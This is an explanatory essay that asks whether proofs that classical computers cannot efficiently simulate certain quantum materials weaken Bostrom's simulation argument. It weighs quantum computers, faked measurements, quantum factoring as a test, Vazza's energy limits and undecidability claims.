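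Quantum computers don't have an advantage on every problem. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof from November 2026 that rules out one possible class of speedups, those for yes-or-no questions about exponentially many random bits. Aaronson had expected this result, and it doesn't weaken the case for quantum advantage on structured problems.

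P ≠ PSPACE appears to be still unproved in early December 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) responded in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* by raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the field has "no good approaches" to P versus NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, because NP lies within PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE is the weaker statement and could be proved first, but neither post mentions a proof of it, and such a proof would be among the largest results in the field.

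The closest recent progress concerns how much memory a computation needs relative to its running time. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that any computation taking *t* steps can run in memory of about √(*t* log *t*), a result listed in ECCC's preprint index *Reports tagged with P versus PSPACE*. A computation of a trillion steps could therefore run in a few million memory cells, up to a constant factor.

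This yields a separation between time and memory. Some problems require memory of about *n* for inputs of length *n*. If an algorithm could solve such a problem in *n*<sup>1.9</sup> steps, Williams's method would solve it with memory of only about *n*<sup>0.95</sup>, which is impossible. These problems therefore need nearly *n*² steps. Proving P ≠ PSPACE would require ruling out every fixed power of *n*, not only powers below 2.

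Beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. In the same post, Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain NP problems require exponential time. As a result, he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The refutation is a reason to distinguish what is widely believed from what is proved, though it does not make BPP = BQP likely.

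The 2017 theorem avoids these difficulties because it concerns a single method. Ringel and Kovrizhin could therefore prove it without assuming anything about complexity classes, but for the same reason it doesn't bring us closer to a proof of BPP ≠ BQP.

### A few hundred electrons

The press release's claim that a few hundred electrons would need more memory than the universe has atoms is correct for one method, listing a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. If each electron contributes only its spin, up or down, then 300 electrons have 2³⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one number per atom would take about twenty billion universes. The list first exceeds the number of atoms at 266 electrons.

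But a computer doesn't need to store the list. Suppose the quantum system is a circuit, a sequence of simple operations on *n* two-level particles, and someone wants the probability of a particular outcome. The quantum amplitude for that outcome is a sum over paths. Each path is a sequence of arrangements like those in QMC, with one arrangement after every layer of the circuit. The computer calculates one path's contribution, adds it to a running total, erases the path and moves on to the next. The probability is the squared size of the final total.

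For 300 particles and a circuit of 1,000 layers, a path takes about 300,000 bits to write down, or less than 40 kilobytes. The running total needs high precision because many small errors could add up, but the whole calculation still fits in under a megabyte. It would take far too long, however, because there are about 10<sup>90,000</sup> paths, more than any computer in our universe could go through. The standard proof that BQP lies within PSPACE uses the same procedure.

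The press release's figure therefore applies to writing out the full state, and memory is not the fundamental obstacle. Exponential time is still an obstacle for any simulator that has to finish quickly, but Aaronson's fourth objection is that a simulator outside our universe need not finish quickly.

For many systems, even the exponential time can be avoided. In their largest calculation with a nonzero field, Nasu and colleagues simulated 288 spins, which have about 5 × 10⁸⁶ possible arrangements, several million times the number of atoms in the universe. In zero field, they simulated up to 800 spins. Their program didn't need to list every arrangement because it used the structure of the model and computed only averages.

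### Quantum computers

Aaronson's third objection is that even if someone had proved BPP ≠ BQP and engineers had built large quantum computers, the universe could still be a simulation running on a quantum computer. Ringel conceded this in his Popular Science interview.

Richard Feynman proposed quantum computers for simulating physics in 1982, and Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 why they would be good at it. In a local system, the Hamiltonian is a sum of terms, *H* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*<sub>*m*</sub>, each involving a few neighbouring sites. To evolve the system for a time *t*, the computer divides *t* into *r* short steps and applies the terms one after another in each step:

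exp(−*iHt*) ≈ [exp(−*iH*₁*t*/*r*) exp(−*iH*₂*t*/*r*) … exp(−*iH*<sub>*m*</sub>*t*/*r*)]<sup>*r*</sup>

Each factor acts on a few sites, so it takes only a few elementary operations. The approximation has an error because the order of the terms matters, but the error shrinks as *r* grows. For *N* sites with short-range interactions, keeping the error to at most ε requires about *N*²*t*²/ε operations. With 300 sites, *t* = 10 in natural units and ε = 0.01, that is roughly a billion. Doubling the number of sites quadruples the count.

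A quantum computer represents the numbers from these steps as amplitudes, which can be negative or complex and can cancel physically. It therefore avoids the sign problem, which arises in QMC because QMC has to treat those numbers as probabilities. The method does not depend on whether the system is chiral, so it applies to lattice models of the FQHE as well as to Kitaev's magnet. It is unknown whether it extends to all of physics, including quantum gravity.

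Simulating how a system changes is easier than finding its ground state. For local Hamiltonians in general, estimating the lowest energy is as hard as any problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Most experts doubt that even quantum computers can solve all such problems efficiently. Estimating the lowest energy is hard because a Hamiltonian can encode a difficult puzzle whose solution is its lowest-energy state.

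This matters to physicists who want to know the ground state of a new material, but less for simulating a world, because real materials do not always reach their ground states either. Window glass, for example, stays disordered although a crystal would have lower energy. If a material does reach its ground state when someone cools it in a laboratory, a quantum computer can simulate the material together with its refrigerator and reach the same state in a comparable number of steps.

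Physicists have already prepared a chiral phase on a quantum processor. In *Probing topological matter and fermion dynamics on a neutral-atom quantum computer*, Simon Evered, Marcin Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) used individual atoms as quantum bits and moved them so that they interacted in the pattern of Kitaev's honeycomb. They created the long-range entanglement that the phase requires by measuring some of the atoms and adjusting the others according to the results. They then applied a repeating sequence of operations to imitate the model's interactions. To identify the phase, they measured its Chern number, which counts one-way edge channels. It was odd, as theory predicts for the phase in which Nasu and colleagues had computed the thermal Hall conductivity. The experiment shows that a quantum computer can produce a phase that, according to the theorem, local sign-free QMC cannot simulate.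 It does not demonstrate a quantum advantage, because the model is exactly solvable and a classical computer could check the result.

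## Does the result weaken Bostrom's simulation argument?

The 2017 theorem would weaken the argument only if simulators had to compute quantum materials faithfully, and Bostrom never assumed they would. A physics result could still matter, because his argument depends on how much computing an advanced civilization can do.

### The argument of 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, begins with substrate-independence, the thesis that a mind can run on hardware other than a brain. He needs only a weak version, which he takes as given. In this version, a computer that reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would have conscious experiences.

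Bostrom then estimates the computation needed for an ancestor-simulation, his term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. He cites estimates of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second for one human brain, multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The product is about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, but he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could complete 10³⁶ in a millionth of a second.

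The argument itself needs three quantities. Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows. Let *f*<sub>I</sub> be the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N*<sub>I</sub> the average number that the interested ones run. If a simulated history contains as many people as an original one, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

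*f*<sub>sim</sub> = *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N*<sub>I</sub> / (*f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N*<sub>I</sub> + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. The product is then 100, and *f*<sub>sim</sub> is 100/101, or about 99%. Bostrom thinks *N*<sub>I</sub> could be far larger than a million, so he concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

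1. Almost no human-level civilizations reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from the third proposition to a belief about ourselves. If a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, we should assign probability *x* to living in one. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should put your own chance of carrying it at 60%.

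### If simulations were too expensive

Physics has little bearing on whether civilizations survive or what they want, but it could undermine the premise that they could run very many ancestor-simulations. Suppose someone proved that even one convincing ancestor-simulation requires more resources than any civilization in a universe like ours could obtain. *N*<sub>I</sub> would then be zero, so *f*<sub>sim</sub> would be zero too, and the simulation hypothesis would lose the support that Bostrom's argument gives it.

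If civilizations could not run ancestor-simulations, the three-way disjunction would still hold, because its second proposition, that they do not run them, would be true. Bostrom's definition of *f*<sub>I</sub> includes individuals who have "sufficient resources" as well as the interest. But the disjunction would be much less interesting. In the original argument, the second proposition is surprising because it requires nearly all advanced civilizations to give up, or effectively ban, something they could easily do. If they lack the resources, there is no need to explain their motives.

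The simulation hypothesis could still be true. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* distinguishes two cases. If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality evidently permits simulations, whatever our own physics suggests. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and only then could we infer what our descendants can do from a limit discovered in our laboratories. Simulators with different physics would remain possible, but Bostrom's argument would no longer be a reason to expect them.

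### Why the simulators cannot be gods

Aaronson's fourth objection to the headlines was that a simulator with a classical computer could spend a trillion years on each second of our experience. We would not notice the delay, because our sense of time would depend only on the simulated seconds.

Two commenters below Aaronson's post pointed out that Bostrom cannot use this reply. The first, Joshua, noted that an ancestor-simulation runs in a universe with the same basic physics as ours. If classical computers need exponential time to simulate quantum ones, at least purely classical ancestor-simulations would be ruled out. The second added that Bostrom's argument depends on counting simulated people, and that the count relies on the simulators being much like us. A sufficiently strong lower bound on the computation needed to simulate physics would therefore make this form of the hypothesis "effectively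 falsifiable".

They are right about the structure of the argument. If each simulated second took a trillion years to compute, one simulated century would take about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than two hundred billion times the present age of the universe. A civilization with our physics could hardly finish one simulation, let alone the enormous number that the formula requires. Aaronson's objection still counters the headlines' claim that the bare hypothesis had been refuted. In a later comment he described it as a general-purpose answer to any purported disproof.

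Aaronson later raised a related difficulty in *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024). He reasons that our descendants' computers must fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a universe larger than the one we see, and so is not our descendant. He accepts that a low-resolution simulation might escape this, but finds the idea "metaphysically confusing".

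However, the commenters' objection doesn't account for quantum computers. If the simulators have our physics, they can build quantum computers and avoid the exponential growth in computing resources for the lattice systems in the 2017 theorem. Aaronson made this point in his reply to Joshua, asking why our remote descendants wouldn't use them.

But quantum computers alone would not allow as many simulations as Bostrom's argument needs. A straightforward simulation on a quantum computer needs roughly one quantum bit (qubit) for every two-level particle. A faithful copy of the Earth would therefore take a machine with about as many working parts as the Earth has particles, and no civilization could run a million copies on one planet. *N*<sub>I</sub> can be large only if the simulations leave out most of the physics.

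### What a simulator can leave out

Bostrom's 2003 argument requires only that the simulated people notice nothing wrong. He excluded simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level, which he called "obviously infeasible, unless radically new physics is discovered". A simulator could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in compressed form, and fill in microscopic details when someone looks. This is why his estimate of the computing power needed is almost entirely for simulating brains.

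In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom gives the same reply to Ringel and Kovrizhin by name. He writes that simulators could use quantum computers, and that they could also "cheat" by producing results that only look right to us, altering instrument readings and data files if necessary.

The thermal Hall effect shows how cheap the cheating can be. In ordinary units, the conductance of a quantized phase is

*K* = *c* π²*k*<sub>B</sub>²*T*/3*h*

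where *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the chiral central charge. Suppose that a simulated physicist cools a sample with *c* = 1 to 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and then warms one edge by a thousandth of a degree. The formula gives a heat current of about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. The simulator reads the temperatures off the simulated thermometers, looks up *c*, does a few multiplications and adds some realistic noise. All this takes perhaps a hundred operations, while the physicist's brain takes at least 10¹⁴ every second.

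The quantization that obstructs local sign-free QMC thus also makes the measurement easy to fake.

When a real sample's conductance is not at the quantized value, it may vary with temperature, impurities and magnetic field strength, so the program also needs a plausible curve for each. In an ancestor-simulation, the simulators might look up what their own physicists measured. For a material that nobody in their history studied, they would have to invent an answer and keep it consistent with every other experiment on the same material.

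Consistency is the least developed part of Bostrom's reply. A commenter on Aaronson's 2024 post, signing as Sabine, asked how any program could give the right answers on demand without simulating everything, and suggested that climate scientists would love to have one. The FAQ relies on superintelligent AI to invent details and fix contradictions. That may be possible, but Bostrom doesn't explain how it would work or estimate how much computation it would take, so his estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations does not include it.

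### Results that are hard to fake

Bostrom recognized one exception in 2003. People sometimes build devices that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results they can check independently. His main example is a computer. Because users may check its output, a simulator cannot simply invent a plausible one, and may have to simulate the machine down to its individual logic elements. Bostrom thought this "presents no problem", since all our computing power is negligible by posthuman standards.

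That answer works for classical computers, but there may be no similarly efficient way to describe a quantum computer. The table shows the computing resources Bostrom's planet-sized machine would need to simulate a quantum circuit of 10,000 operations by brute force, updating one number for every possible arrangement of the qubits at each step.

| Qubits | Classical operations | Time at 10⁴² operations per second |
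|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁻²³ seconds |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 13 nanoseconds |
| 150 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ | 5 months |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁴ | 500 trillion years |

By 2025, laboratories were running processors with about a hundred qubits. Simulating one such circuit exactly would take about 10³⁴ operations, or 13 nanoseconds on Bostrom's planetary-mass computer. That number of operations is within his range for simulating the entire mental history of humankind, so a simulator that had planned only for the computation in human brains would notice the extra load. Another hundred qubits would make brute-force simulation infeasible.

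These figures are for the crudest method, and a simulator would usually have better methods available. Noise in a real processor makes its output easier to imitate. Some experiments, including the preparation of Kitaev's phase with neutral atoms, also have structure that classical programs can exploit.

The simulator has to get an answer right only if someone inside the simulation can check it. When a quantum computer produces random samples that no classical computer can verify, the simulator may be able to substitute other samples without anyone noticing. Factoring is much harder to fake because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. A large quantum computer could find the prime factors of a number with thousands of digits, which no known classical algorithm can do efficiently.

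Even then, if someone inside the simulation made the number by multiplying two secret primes, the simulator could read the primes from the memory of the simulated computer that generated them. A better test would use numbers whose factors nobody has ever known, such as large numbers picked at random. Correctly factoring a series of them would be strong evidence against a classical simulator with resources like those in Bostrom's estimate, unless an efficient classical factoring algorithm exists.

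Aaronson suggested in 2017 that one of the main scientific reasons to build large quantum computers is to test whether we live in a world that approximates quantum mechanics only as needed. Factoring large numbers on such a computer would also affect Bostrom's indifference principle, which applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to. People in classical simulations with little computing power would not see these factorizations, so we could exclude those simulations from the count, but not simulations that run on quantum computers.

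### Editing memories

Bostrom also replies that if an error occurs, the simulators can edit the brains of everyone who noticed it, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Rerunning does not produce the missing factors, but the simulators could make the quantum computer break down each time, or make everyone who multiplies the wrong factors believe that the product is correct. They would have to do this for every later check and record, but that might still take far less computation than an exponential calculation.

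This reply adequately explains how simulators could keep us from finding out that we are in a simulation. It was already in Bostrom's 2003 paper, so he did not invent it to escape a failed prediction. But it works equally well against every possible experiment, so anyone who relies on it has to give up the idea that a physics experiment could refute the simulation hypothesis.

It also casts doubt on the argument's starting point. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the argument uses empirical findings about brains and computers to reach a conclusion that, if true, would probably make our empirical methods unreliable. He would therefore reject the indifference principle and give very little credence to scenarios in which our experience deceives us.

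The FAQ's division into two cases partly answers this, because Bostrom needs our findings to be accurate only if we are not in a simulation. It doesn't answer Schwarz's point about where to begin. If the simulators routinely alter what we see and remember, the simulation resembles the deceiving-demon scenarios of traditional scepticism, and most people do not divide their credence evenly between those and ordinary life. Bostrom's argument is stronger if the simulators seldom need to intervene, but a classical simulator would have to intervene more often as we produce more checkable quantum results.

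### Energy limits

Vazza's calculation is the most serious attempt to supply the missing lower bound. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the physics of information. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, and a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

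bits, where *c* is now the speed of light and ħ is *h*/2π. For the Earth this comes to about 10⁷⁵ bits. Even at the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, encoding them would take as much energy as converting an entire star cluster's mass.

Vazza then tries a coarser Earth. Neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts reach our detectors, some after passing through the planet, and their wavelength is about 10⁻²¹ centimetres. He takes this as the coarsest resolution compatible with experiment, which reduces the requirement to 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. The energy to encode them is only what the Sun emits in two minutes. The time is the problem, because the simulation must advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. On the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a tiny black hole, one simulated second would take between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza gives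 the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds he calculates come to about 1.3 million.)

Vazza's result is more general than the 2017 theorem. His limits come from energy and information, so they apply to every algorithm and to quantum computers. Like Bostrom, he considers simulators bound by our physics, so these limits apply to them too.

But Vazza assumes that the simulator must compute the whole planet at the resolution of the finest experiment. His coarse Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² bit updates per simulated second, while eight billion brains at Bostrom's highest rate need about 10²⁷ operations. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 10⁵⁵ because Vazza's includes the interior of the Earth and Bostrom's covers only people. A simulator who wants us to detect a neutrino needs to produce a signal in the detector, but doesn't need to simulate the rock along the neutrino's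 path. The formula for *I* also gives an upper limit on what a region could hold, which may be far more than a simulator needs to describe it.

In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza anticipates the first of these complaints and replies that a shared and consistent experience "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once people do experiments. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. The objection is fair, although the same article wrongly credits Ringel and Kovrizhin with proving the press release's claim about a few hundred electrons. Large quantum computers would give Vazza a better example than neutrinos, since their results can force a simulator to do real work, but only for the device itself.

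### Undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, try to rule out a simulation by any algorithm, whatever its speed. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Faizal and colleagues infer that reality must include a "non-algorithmic" layer that settles such truths. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

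Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates the mistake with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because computing the next step never requires answering that question. Undecidability would block a simulation of nature only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Faizal and colleagues propose a candidate process, in which gravity collapses quantum superpositions in a way no algorithm can reproduce, but they do not show that it occurs in nature.

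Their other physical examples do not fix this problem. One is the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every local quantum Hamiltonian, whether it has an energy gap, but that proof concerns the limit of infinitely large systems, and a simulator only has to reproduce finite samples over finite times. If someone did discover uncomputable physics, the simulators' universe might have it too, as Aaronson pointed out in a 2024 post. For ancestor-simulations, this reply is even easier to make than the one about unlimited time, because the simulators are supposed to share our physics, although they would still have to find a way to build computers that use it.
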